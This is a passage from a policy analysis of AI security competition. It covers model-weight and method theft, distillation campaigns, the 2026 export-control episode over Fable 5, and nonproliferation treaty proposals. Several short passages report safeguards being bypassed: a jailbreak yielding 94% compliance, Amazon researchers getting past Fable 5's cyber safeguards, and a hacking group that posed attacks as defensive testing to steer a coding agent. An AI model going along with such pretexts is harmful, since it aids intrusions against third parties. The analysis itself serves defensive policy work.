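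RAND's scale is voluntary. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A company that slowed its research on its own to improve security could lose its place to a domestic competitor, and a common requirement would reduce that risk. RAND has studied how regulators enforce security standards in nuclear power, chemicals and health care as possible models for AI. Companies might also need government help. Rosen argues that they need classified threat assessments and specialist security expertise, which they can't easily buy.

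Recent discoveries have made theft more attractive. Shortly before the Financial Times report, American officials disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break some encryption standards. The US National Security Agency called such discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption, although it and other agencies said the risk was not yet immediate and widespread. A spy service that stole a model with this ability might use it to decrypt files it had already collected, possibly including research secrets.

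### Known thefts and leaks

As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But RAND's 2024 report counts one case, or arguably two, in which the weights of one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Both companies publish the weights of many of their models, so these leaks are little evidence of how well the most secretive laboratories protect theirs. The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence of safety, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and a spy service has good reason to keep the theft secret.

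The best-documented theft of research secrets was by an insider. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and took hundreds of confidential documents about its AI chip technology. He was secretly working with two companies in China at the time, according to *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (Tucker, 2024). In November 2023 he pitched a start-up to investors on stage in Beijing (The Wire China, 2026). American police arrested him the following March.

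In January 2026, a San Francisco jury took three hours to find Ding guilty on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage for the benefit of the Chinese government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Each theft count in the original charges carried up to ten years in prison. Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that in September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, fined him $2,500 and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution.

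The restitution is tiny compared with the cost of a frontier training run, and a sentence under a year may not deter an engineer who hopes to found a successful company. The verdict doesn't establish how much any Chinese developer learned from the documents. But an insider with no espionage training could remove a large collection of files from one of the world's best-defended technology companies, and a regime that relies on prosecution acts only after such a theft.

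In 2023, an outside hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Such messages are useful to someone looking for research methods because researchers use them to discuss what worked and what failed.

Contractors can undermine a restricted release even if the model's weights are secure. In a 2026 breach at Anthropic, contractors at companies that label its data exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For about two weeks they could reach Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was otherwise giving only to selected partners. Anthropic closed the route the day it learned of it through an outside tip, and says nobody took any weights.

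### Why methods are harder to protect

The size of model weights makes them harder to steal. RAND estimated that frontier models take up terabytes of storage, and few people who work with a model need to read the whole file. If a laboratory limited outgoing traffic from the servers that hold a one-terabyte model to one megabyte per second, a thief who got in would need more than 11 days to copy it, which would give the defenders time to notice. The same limit would do little to protect research secrets, because a page of text that explains a method could be copied in a few milliseconds.

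Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how complicated it is, so a valuable secret may also be simple enough to steal easily. Their example is the transformer, the design behind most large language models, whose central idea is short enough to leak in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A complete training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to steal, though its designers can remember much of it.

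Laboratories also have to share methods internally. Engineers must know a new training technique to apply it, so it ends up in code, slides, messages and people's memories. The 20 experts in RAND's second study rated human spying as the top threat, including bribery, planted employees and researchers who say too much at a conference. They thought even amateurs could use some routes, such as exposed passwords and careless former employees. RAND lists 44 kinds of attack on methods, compared with 38 on weights.

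Researchers who change employers take what they know with them. A company can take back a departing engineer's laptop, but not her understanding of why an experiment failed. Confidentiality agreements help if the new employer is in the same country and a court will enforce them. They are of little use against a laboratory in a rival state, whose courts may be unwilling to do so.

Laboratories reveal some of their methods in published papers, and outsiders can infer others from a product's speed and behaviour. For example, once OpenAI had shown that a model could improve its answers by reasoning at length before responding, other companies knew that the approach worked. A rival can also train its own model on a product's answers. Within a laboratory, an AI tool such as a coding assistant with access to all of the company's code might reveal a technique to an employee who isn't supposed to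 know it.

The main defence is to divide knowledge into compartments, so that no single thief can take everything. At SL2 this means little more than sharing secrets only with the teams that need to know them. At SL3 the company formally labels its secrets and controls access to each compartment. At SL4 encryption separates the compartments, so that even a planted employee can reach only one, and the company can also set traps, such as inserting false details in documents to trace a leak to its source. At SL5 nobody may work in more than one of the top compartments.

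### What secrecy costs

AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, so strict compartmentalization can slow them down. Someone trying to improve training may need to know what the people working on data or chips have found. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that their experts largely agreed that high security was expensive and necessary against strong attackers, but disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the expense. Those with a background in intelligence mostly considered shielded rooms and soundproofing essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that the expense was justified.

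The formula for the lead can help with this choice. Suppose secrecy makes the leader's algorithms improve 20% more slowly, while the rival keeps its own pace. After a year, the leader's algorithms are about 20% less efficient than they would have been, and its lead is about a month shorter. The theft of a method that doubles efficiency would shorten the lead by about three months, and the theft of methods that raise efficiency tenfold would shorten it by about ten months. Secrecy therefore helps the leader on balance if it reduces the chance of theft enough.

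| Slowdown in the leader's algorithms | Lead lost in a year | Cut in the yearly chance of theft needed to protect a factor of 2 | Cut needed to protect a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 month | 32 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| 50% | 2.4 months | 79 percentage points | 24 percentage points |

If the leader's methods are only twice as good as the rival's, strict secrecy is worthwhile only if theft would be quite likely without it. If they are ten times as good, as Aschenbrenner expected they might become, secrecy could be worthwhile even if it severely slowed the leader. Nobody has measured how much SL4 or SL5 would slow a laboratory, so the percentages are guesses. The estimate also leaves out that publishing less could slow a rival that relies on the leader's papers. But other laboratories might respond by publishing less too, and the leader would lose access to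 their ideas.

Secrecy can also hide dangerous research from people who might object to it. At SL4, companies review what staff publish and restrict what they post on social media, which could stop a researcher from warning the public as well as from revealing a method. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called in December 2026 for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, but each evaluator is another person who could leak or steal secrets. A laboratory could let vetted evaluators work on site and publish their conclusions without the technical details, but outside scientists would then have to trust findings they can't reproduce. RAND's scale includes protection for whistleblowers from SL2 upwards, which matters more as fewer outsiders can see what a company is doing.

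Much of the burden of tighter security is likely to fall on foreign staff. After a case like Ding's, managers may suspect anyone from China, and the vetting required at SL5 could exclude many foreign researchers if a government applies its usual rules for security clearances. The laboratory would lose their skills, and some might take their knowledge to a rival. Nationality is also a poor guide to who will steal. Citizens can be bribed or blackmailed too, and Soviet spies inside the wartime atomic bomb project included American and British citizens. Limiting what each person can access gives some protection without requiring managers to guess who might steal.

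A laboratory can give its weights and methods different levels of protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a company could reasonably aim for SL4 for its weights and SL2 for its methods if it thinks spies are more likely to want the weights. This would spare researchers most of the restrictions. Aschenbrenner would reject that choice because he thinks the methods matter more. Giving weights more protection makes the most sense against a state that has few researchers and mainly wants a finished model.

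The choice is harder because the strongest defences take years to prepare. Builders must construct isolated facilities, and officials must vet staff and check suppliers. For SL5 to protect the lead that Anthropic hopes America will have by 2028, companies would have to start on the buildings and vetting well before they knew whether that lead would exist.

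## Controlling what rivals gain from released models

Even if a laboratory keeps its model's weights secure, a rival can benefit from the model by buying access to it. The rival can use it to write software or break into networks, and can distil it by training its own model on the answers. If a developer publishes the weights, the rival can download the whole model.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a weaker model, the student, trains partly on text written by a stronger model, the teacher. The student's developer sends the teacher many questions, discards the bad answers and trains the student on the good ones. The student learns from these answers how to split a problem into steps, when to run a program and how to recover from a mistake. Without a teacher, the developer would have to pay experts to write such examples or let its own model find them by costly trial and error.

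A teacher model can also help to train a student model by reinforcement learning, which developers often use to improve models. The student attempts a task many times, and training favours the attempts that score best. A good teacher can both set the tasks and score the attempts.

However, the customer gets only text, and learns neither the weights nor how the developer trained the model. The customer also doesn't usually see the probabilities the teacher gave to the words it did not choose, which would make much richer training data. The student has to be a capable model already, so its developer still needs chips and engineers. The student also learns mainly the skills that the questions covered. A model trained on a million answers about programming may pick up the teacher's confident tone on medicine without the knowledge behind it. Because a teacher has to exist before anyone can copy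 it, distillation helps a follower stay close to the leader much more than it helps them overtake.

### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

| Laboratory | Exchanges claimed | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
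|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, harmless-looking replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, control of a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

That is an average of about 700 exchanges per account, so a single account may not have looked unusual. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. It says the laboratories went through resellers, which spread the requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

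Anthropic traced the accounts through IP addresses and other technical records, and in DeepSeek's case it traced them to particular researchers. Anthropic competes with all three companies, and outsiders can't check its attribution because it did not publish the records. But it says industry partners saw some of the same actors on their own platforms. OpenAI and Google have also condemned distillation attacks.

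Anthropic's post includes no reply from the accused companies. DeepSeek had answered a similar charge in September 2025, when it told the reviewers of a paper in *Nature* that it had not trained its R1 model on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the training data for R1's base model included AI-generated text already on the web. The denial does not cover Claude or DeepSeek's later models.

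It is unclear whether distillation of this kind breaks American law. Anthropic complained that it violated the company's terms of service and regional restrictions, and by May wanted Congress to clarify that such attacks are illegal. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins, since developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. In May Anthropic also reported that the White House science office had published a memo on the attacks and that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill against them. American courts have little power over a laboratory in Beijing, so such a law would probably matter most for resellers and any American companies that serve them.

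### How much distillation explains

Anthropic says the progress of Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on abilities they extracted from American models. Chan told Congress that distillation explains only part of that progress. Both could be right, and neither estimates how much of the progress comes from distillation.

The volume of data gives some idea of what distillation could do. If an average answer was 2,000 tokens long, or about 1,500 words, MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges would contain 26 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, more than 500 times as many, so answers on this scale can't replace the bulk of a model's training. But developers use such examples late in training, when a small amount can have a large effect. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by R1, to make much smaller open models far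 better at reasoning. MiniMax's alleged exchanges number 16 times as many, and DeepSeek's less than a fifth as many. The gain would probably be smaller for a model already close to the frontier.

Distillation is also cheap. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, 26 billion tokens would cost $650,000, less than 1% of the training cost RAND cites for GPT-4.

The formula for converting a compute advantage into a lead gives another rough check. With effective compute growing fifteenfold a year, a fivefold advantage would account for the seven-month average gap that Epoch AI measured, without any effect from distillation. An elevenfold advantage, the figure Anthropic cites for a future with tighter controls, would give a lead of almost 11 months. Distillation might explain why the measured gap is four months shorter, but so might published research or benchmarks that overstate the follower's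 abilities. Nobody knows the current compute advantage well enough to choose between these cases.

Models that the leader withholds could provide a better test. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so Chinese laboratories had much less chance to copy it. If they depend heavily on distillation, they should take longer to match the skills in which Mythos stood out than to match those of publicly sold models. The evidence so far is mixed. Kimi K3 did poorly at turning software flaws into full attacks, which fits this prediction but could also be explained by a shortage of compute. AEI, a conservative American think tank, wrote that a Chinese model released in June might match Mythos on cybersecurity. AISI's tests make that doubtful, since GLM-5.2, among the strongest open models that summer, only matched closed models released four to seven months before it.

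#### Defences and their costs

A developer can look for similar requests that arrive from hundreds of accounts at once, hide the model's reasoning, and check who its customers are. Anthropic has built detectors for these patterns and shares technical evidence with other laboratories and cloud companies. It has also tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudulent users exploited most. These measures also burden honest customers. For example, an academic who sends a model 10,000 similar questions to measure its biases looks much like a distiller.

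Anthropic's argument that chip controls also help, because distillation at scale requires advanced chips, seems only partly right. The leader's own chips produce the answers that the student trains on, and training once on 26 billion tokens takes a small fraction of the compute of a full training run. A chip shortage does more to hinder building a good student in the first place, and any reinforcement learning that follows distillation.

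Withholding the model works best, but the leader gives up the sales that pay for its next cluster. As a compromise, the leader can use a new model internally or with trusted partners for some months before selling it. Followers can't start copying the model until sales begin, so each month of delay can preserve up to a month of the lead that distillation would otherwise erase.

### Open-weight models

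A developer that publishes a model's weights reveals much that distillation does not, including the architecture and the probabilities for every word, though it may keep the training data and code private. It can't withdraw the model later, because users keep copies on their own machines and pass them on. Nor can it see what they do with the model or fix faults in their copies. By contrast, Anthropic was able to withdraw two hosted models within hours in June 2026 because customers had reached them only through its servers.

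Safeguards are equally hard to maintain. Users can train an open model not to refuse dangerous requests, and some models refuse few of them to begin with. According to Anthropic, CAISI found that one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

Chips still limit who can use the largest open models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need 35 H100s just to hold the model, or 18 if each parameter were compressed to half a byte. A rival state or a large company can easily afford this. A small group would have to rent the chips or wait for a smaller model with the same ability. Recent experience suggests the wait would be a year or two.

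A government's options depend on which country's company publishes the model. If a company in the leading country publishes a frontier model, every rival immediately catches up with that model. If a company in a follower country publishes one, the leader keeps its lead over that country, but terrorists and criminals get the model too. The leader can't prevent this alone. The United States could license or forbid open releases by American companies, but it has no authority over releases by Moonshot, a Chinese company.

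American bills against Chinese AI models restrict the people who use them. A bill Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would ban imports of Chinese AI technology, which could make it illegal for an American to download DeepSeek's weights. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced that June, would only bar federal agencies from using AI from China and other adversaries. These bills may protect American data or reduce Chinese companies' market share, but they would do nothing for nonproliferation, because attackers outside the United States could still download the models.

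Chinese companies and their government will decide whether to stop publishing model weights. In May 2026 Anthropic thought that Chinese laboratories were moving away from open release. But two months later Moonshot presented Kimi K3 as the first open model of its size and promised the full weights within 11 days. Beijing could overrule the companies. Compliance Week, a trade publication, notes that China published rules for releasing models in 2023 and would need only a few additions to control whether weights cross its borders. Woodward and Rogoyski cite analysts who think Beijing might change course if, for example, someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. That is a reason for the United States to raise open weights in its talks with China about terrorists and criminals, where their interests are closest.

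Past attempts to restrict software are discouraging. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and open-source programs, and officials had dismantled most of the controls by 2000. Frontier models are harder to reproduce, since only a few companies can train one, whereas a good mathematician could write an encryption program on a home computer. Controls therefore have a chance of working if they apply before those companies publish their models, but almost no chance afterwards.

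### Foreign customers and export law

A rival can benefit from a hosted model without copying it. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories use American models to speed up their own AI research. In September 2025 it also detected a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the group used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations, and that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work after the group presented the attacks as defensive testing. A few of the intrusions succeeded before Anthropic intervened. Nobody could have intervened if the group had been using an open model.

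Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends that governments control access to models in use as well as to chips, because rivals will evade any single control. The United States has twice tried to control models.

#### The control on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created an entry on the American control list, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If it averages 40% of that during training, a cluster of 100,000 needs about a month to reach the threshold. By the same arithmetic, DeepSeek's V3 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, a twenty-fifth of the threshold. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need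 about a ninth as many in two years, and a fixed threshold will no longer cover it.

The entry fitted export law well, because weights are a file and sending a file abroad is a transfer. But it did not cover published weights, so a company would have needed a licence to send its weights to many foreign customers but not to publish them. The entry also did not affect people who use a hosted model, since the weights stay on the developer's servers.

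Lawyers disagree about the legal status of 4E091 since the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the rule as rescinded, while Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by the law firm Mayer Brown, says only that officials have a policy of not enforcing it. If the rule is merely unenforced, Commerce could presumably revive the control more quickly.

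#### The directive of June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials about the finding.

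On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have access to either model. A "foreign person" is anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the requirement covered Anthropic's foreign researchers as well as a French student in Boston. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. To be sure of complying, it disabled both models for all customers, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains. Its older models stayed available.

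*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares the two sides' accounts of the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the technique could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the tester had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that in one case the model had also written code to exploit a flaw, and that every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If that is correct, the order did not deny China this ability, because a Chinese company already had it. But the evidence comes from Anthropic, and the government did not publish its own.

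Officials may also have wanted to prevent distillation. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, which raised fears that the group would distil the model. The report rests on a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the matter. A nationality rule would have been a poor defence against distillation, because the resellers in the distillation campaigns already hid who their customers were. Only withdrawing the model completely would have stopped them.

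On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. DW reports that he tied the decision to commitments by Anthropic. The company had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless programming requests. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about misuse, and computing power for testing. Officials thus used an export control to change how a domestic company builds and releases its products.

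#### Is a model's answer an export?

The letter cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act lets officials put interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets them tell a company that a particular export needs a licence because it might serve military intelligence in countries such as China or Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers consider it unprecedented to use such grounds for a worldwide rule that covers every foreigner, whatever the purpose.

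The main legal difficulty is whether answering a customer's question counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. But a user of Fable 5 sees its answers but not its weights or source code. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and in 2016 it said that potential access to technology was not a release.

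*Is Access to Fable an Export?* expects Commerce to argue that distillation makes access equivalent to release. The essay's counterexample is ordinary software. The deemed-export rule exempts the version that customers run, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The limits of distillation also count against Commerce, because millions of coordinated questions might amount to a transfer of ability, but a Canadian lawyer's request for help with a contract can't.

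Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, in which a dangerous answer, such as working attack code, is itself controlled technology. The government could then require a developer to keep such answers from foreigners. To justify a ban on all foreign use, it would have to show that the developer's filters don't work, which was what the two sides disputed.

| | ECCN 4E091 | June 2026 directive |
|---|---|---|
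| What needed a licence | Transfer of unpublished weights | Any foreign person's access to the model |
| Which models | All those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Form | Published regulation | Letter to one company, effective at once |
| Effect on foreign users of a hosted model | None | Complete loss of access |
| Outcome | Never enforced | Lifted after 18 days |

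The control on weights had clear legal grounds but didn't affect the service, while the directive affected it immediately on doubtful grounds. An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers, and Commerce lifted the directive a week later. The November rule on remote access to chips avoids some of this legal difficulty because it mostly requires licences for shipping chips to a data centre, and chips are clearly exportable goods.

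Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that BIS could publish a temporary control with technical criteria, so that developers know in advance which abilities will worry the government. That would fix the lack of notice but not the doubt about BIS's authority, which only Congress or the courts can settle. It also would not make users' nationality easier to check. To check every customer, a developer would need passports or similar documents from hundreds of millions of people. Rules that apply only to the most dangerous functions would be much easier to enforce. According to NCUSCR, an American organisation that promotes relations with China, lawmakers and regulators were still considering export controls and licences for the most powerful models after the restoration.

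#### The reaction of allies

The order treated allies the same as adversaries. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one. The European Union had to negotiate with the White House for access to a commercial product. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that President Macron explored at a G7 meeting on 17 June whether trusted partners could deploy the most advanced models. The trusted partners Washington approved nine days later were American organisations.

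*'Wake-up call'* (Rennolds, 2026) collected responses from European politicians of very different parties, who drew the same conclusion. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that others can "unplug" an infrastructure whose models and computing power a country does not control. Al Carns, until that week Britain's armed forces minister, said British hospitals had been piloting the model. Several French politicians called for more support for Mistral, France's leading AI developer. The legal scholar Théodore Christakis disagreed with the alarm in *The Anthropic episode*, arguing that the order was probably a response to a security problem and certainly not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He may be right about the motive, but a hospital that loses its software without notice has the same problem whatever the motive was.

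Allies that fear another withdrawal can turn to open-weight models, and the best of those are Chinese. CEPA, a think tank that works on relations between America and Europe, argues that the ban helped make them attractive, since no country can suddenly switch them off. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode to satellite navigation. The United States long kept the power to degrade or deny its GPS signal, and Europe, though a longtime ally, eventually paid for its own system, Galileo. Many countries that could not build a frontier model of their own could run an open one on chips they already have.

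The United States also needs these governments' help with its other controls. One complaint in *Emergency Pod*, a podcast with Chris McGuire (Schneider 2026), was that Canadians had lost access to American models while loopholes still let the chips behind those models go to China. The Netherlands also lost access, and its government decides whether ASML may sell lithography machines to Chinese factories.

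## Suppressing rival projects by agreement

A government that only wants a lead can tolerate some smuggled chips and stolen methods, because the rival still ends up behind. If the aim is to stop anyone outside a permitted group from building frontier AI, a single large project can defeat it, so inspectors have to find every one. An agreement with this aim also has to offer the excluded states a reason to comply, since they would be giving up a technology they might otherwise build. Most proposals borrow from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which faced both problems.

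### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and has about 190 members. It lets five of them keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested one before 1967. The other members promise never to acquire any. In return they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, with help from states that already have it, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. More than half a century later the five still have their weapons, which many other members resent. The United States had also promised, outside the treaty, to defend some states, including West Germany, Japan and South Korea, which made it easier for them to do without a bomb.

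Each member without nuclear weapons tells the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. IAEA inspectors compare these declarations with their own measurements, and leave cameras and seals to show whether anyone has moved the material. They look for the loss of a "significant quantity", such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, and aim to detect it within a month if the plutonium is ready for use in a weapon.

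Accounting works only for material the inspectors know about. Iraq was a member and had inspected sites, but it ran a secret uranium enrichment programme elsewhere, which inspectors discovered only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA then drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared sites in states that accept it.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three acquired nuclear weapons, though Israel has never confirmed it. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Even so, the record is better than many expected. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have the bomb in the 1970s, and today nine do. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. But four new nuclear states in five decades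 would be a poor result for an AI agreement if, as Aschenbrenner fears, one violator could gain a decisive advantage within months.

### How well the comparison fits AI

Belfield's proposal for a nonproliferation treaty on advanced chips relies on the resemblance between AI chips and plutonium, which are both physical, scarce and very hard to make. However, a developer with fewer chips can compensate by training for longer, whereas a state with too little plutonium for a bomb can't make up the shortfall by waiting. An eighth of the chips can train the same model in roughly eight times as long, so inspectors can't ignore a small cluster unless they know how long it runs.

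Chips are also harder than uranium to sort into civilian and military. Fuel for a power station usually contains 3 to 5% uranium-235 and bomb-grade uranium about 90%, and an instrument can measure the difference. The same chip can serve a permitted chatbot or train a forbidden model, so inspectors have to find out what it is being used for.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could offer states nuclear power without bombs because a country can run reactors without building weapons. But a model that writes software for a bank can also write it for an army, so a state that gives up frontier AI gives up much more than a weapon and will want more in return. The obvious thing to offer is access to the leader's models. After the suspension of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, however, even an ally would want a stronger guarantee than a promise of access.

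Leaving an AI agreement would also be quicker than leaving the nuclear treaty, which requires three months' notice. North Korea tested its first bomb more than three years after it announced its withdrawal from the treaty. A state that left an AI agreement with its data centres intact could start a large training run the same day.

Kapoor, Narayanan and Toner consider nonproliferation the wrong model, but their objections are stronger for small groups and existing abilities than for a treaty on the largest training runs. In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) is more hopeful and outlines workable ways to verify some international agreements on AI. Harack expects severe political difficulty with detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, such as weapons, so a treaty would have a better chance if it covered data centres and left out drones.

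Military data centres would still be a problem. The five nuclear powers did not have to open their weapons sites to the IAEA. But if the United States and China made an AI agreement, neither could safely let the other exempt its military data centres, because a forbidden project would probably be there.

### Aschenbrenner's offer from a position of strength

Aschenbrenner's plan is closest to the nuclear treaty, because a small group of countries would build the technology and a larger group would abstain. In *Situational Awareness*, he proposes that the United States develop superintelligence with close allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. His precedent is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, under which Britain and America pooled their work on the atomic bomb. The coalition would offer shared benefits and noninterference to a wider group of countries, including non-democracies. In return,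 those countries would start no superintelligence projects of their own and would accept restrictions on uses with military value.

He says little about how anyone would check compliance. He expects most governments to agree, because a state that refused would get none of the benefits and would face a coalition with far better AI.

The offer is hard to time. China has little reason to accept while it is close enough to believe it can catch up, as McGuire said on a panel reported in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If the leader waits until it is far ahead, China has to trust a promise that nobody could enforce. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, writes that a deal preserving a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing "less like arms control than technologically enforced containment". A government that expects to end up in that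 position may prefer to sabotage the leader's project first.

### The MIRI draft, which binds both sides

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, sets out the agreed halt described earlier. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations worldwide. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and could do smaller ones freely.

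These limits are low. Running at 40% of their top speed, ten H100s would reach the lower limit in about a month, and a thousand would reach the upper limit in the same time. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B each took four to five times the computation the draft would allow. The draft sets cautious limits because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms will get more out of the same computation. Governments could change the limits during the negotiations or later.

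To enforce the limits, the coalition would first have to find the world's existing AI chips. Intelligence agencies and police would combine sales records, mandatory reports, data on power use, tips from whistleblowers and inspections on demand. They would monitor the chips they found and track new ones from the factory onwards. Inspectors would check compliance with the ban on dangerous research partly by interviewing researchers, which is much more intrusive than counting chips. It may also be less reliable, since many algorithmic discoveries need only a small cluster.

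An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with only the United States and China as members at first. Each would keep its own means of checking the other. With two members, though, either could presumably block a decision the other thought urgent.

The draft has to cover other countries because a partial halt would not last. By the draft's estimates, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if America paused alone, and the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years if both countries paused. The coalition would offer hesitant states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A state that refused would face export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and the coalition would disrupt its project if these failed.

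China might find these terms fairer than Aschenbrenner's, since they would not freeze it in second place while America advanced. Washington would give up the most. The proposal admits that the agreement would end the American lead, might leak sensitive information to inspectors and lacks the political support it needs. President Trump told the summit in Shenzhen that the technology is "almost completely good", VOA reported, and a government that believes this has no reason to accept such losses.

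### Plan A, which lets both countries keep building

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, uses a fictional history to recommend a deal in which America and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Both countries keep developing AI under a joint regime. A short outside summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), gives the timetable. Computing power and AI abilities grow quickly in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s developers pause at models about as capable as a human genius and work on alignment, then deploy millions of these systems.

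In the same summary, the two governments track 98.5% of AI chips through audited data centres called "whitesites". The technology for checking them takes one or two years to develop. The plan assumes it will be about ten years before people can build large amounts of untraceable computing power. This is an estimate of how long the accounting could work, and either government could end the deal sooner.

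The aim is a "trustless" deal. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that neither side can break such a deal, because both know where the chips are. Critics called the tracking a "global panopticon", which seems exaggerated for a system that tracks chips in data centres, where most of the chips that matter are. The description would fit better if governments also tracked the chips in people's homes.

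#### What 1.5% of the chips could do

By McGuire's figures, Nvidia alone makes about 11 million AI chips in 2025 and 2026. If 1.5% of them were not counted, one secret project could, in the worst case, have all of those roughly 170,000 chips. Even if each were only as fast as an H100, the project could exceed the MIRI draft's upper limit in about four hours.

The monitored projects have 98.5% of the chips, which gives them about 66 times as much compute as the secret project. The secret project stays behind while they advance but can catch up if they pause, so the danger depends on which they do. The earlier formula gives a rough idea of how long catching up would take at three invented rates of growth in effective compute.

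| What the secret project can improve | Growth per year | Time to reach the paused projects |
|---|---|---|
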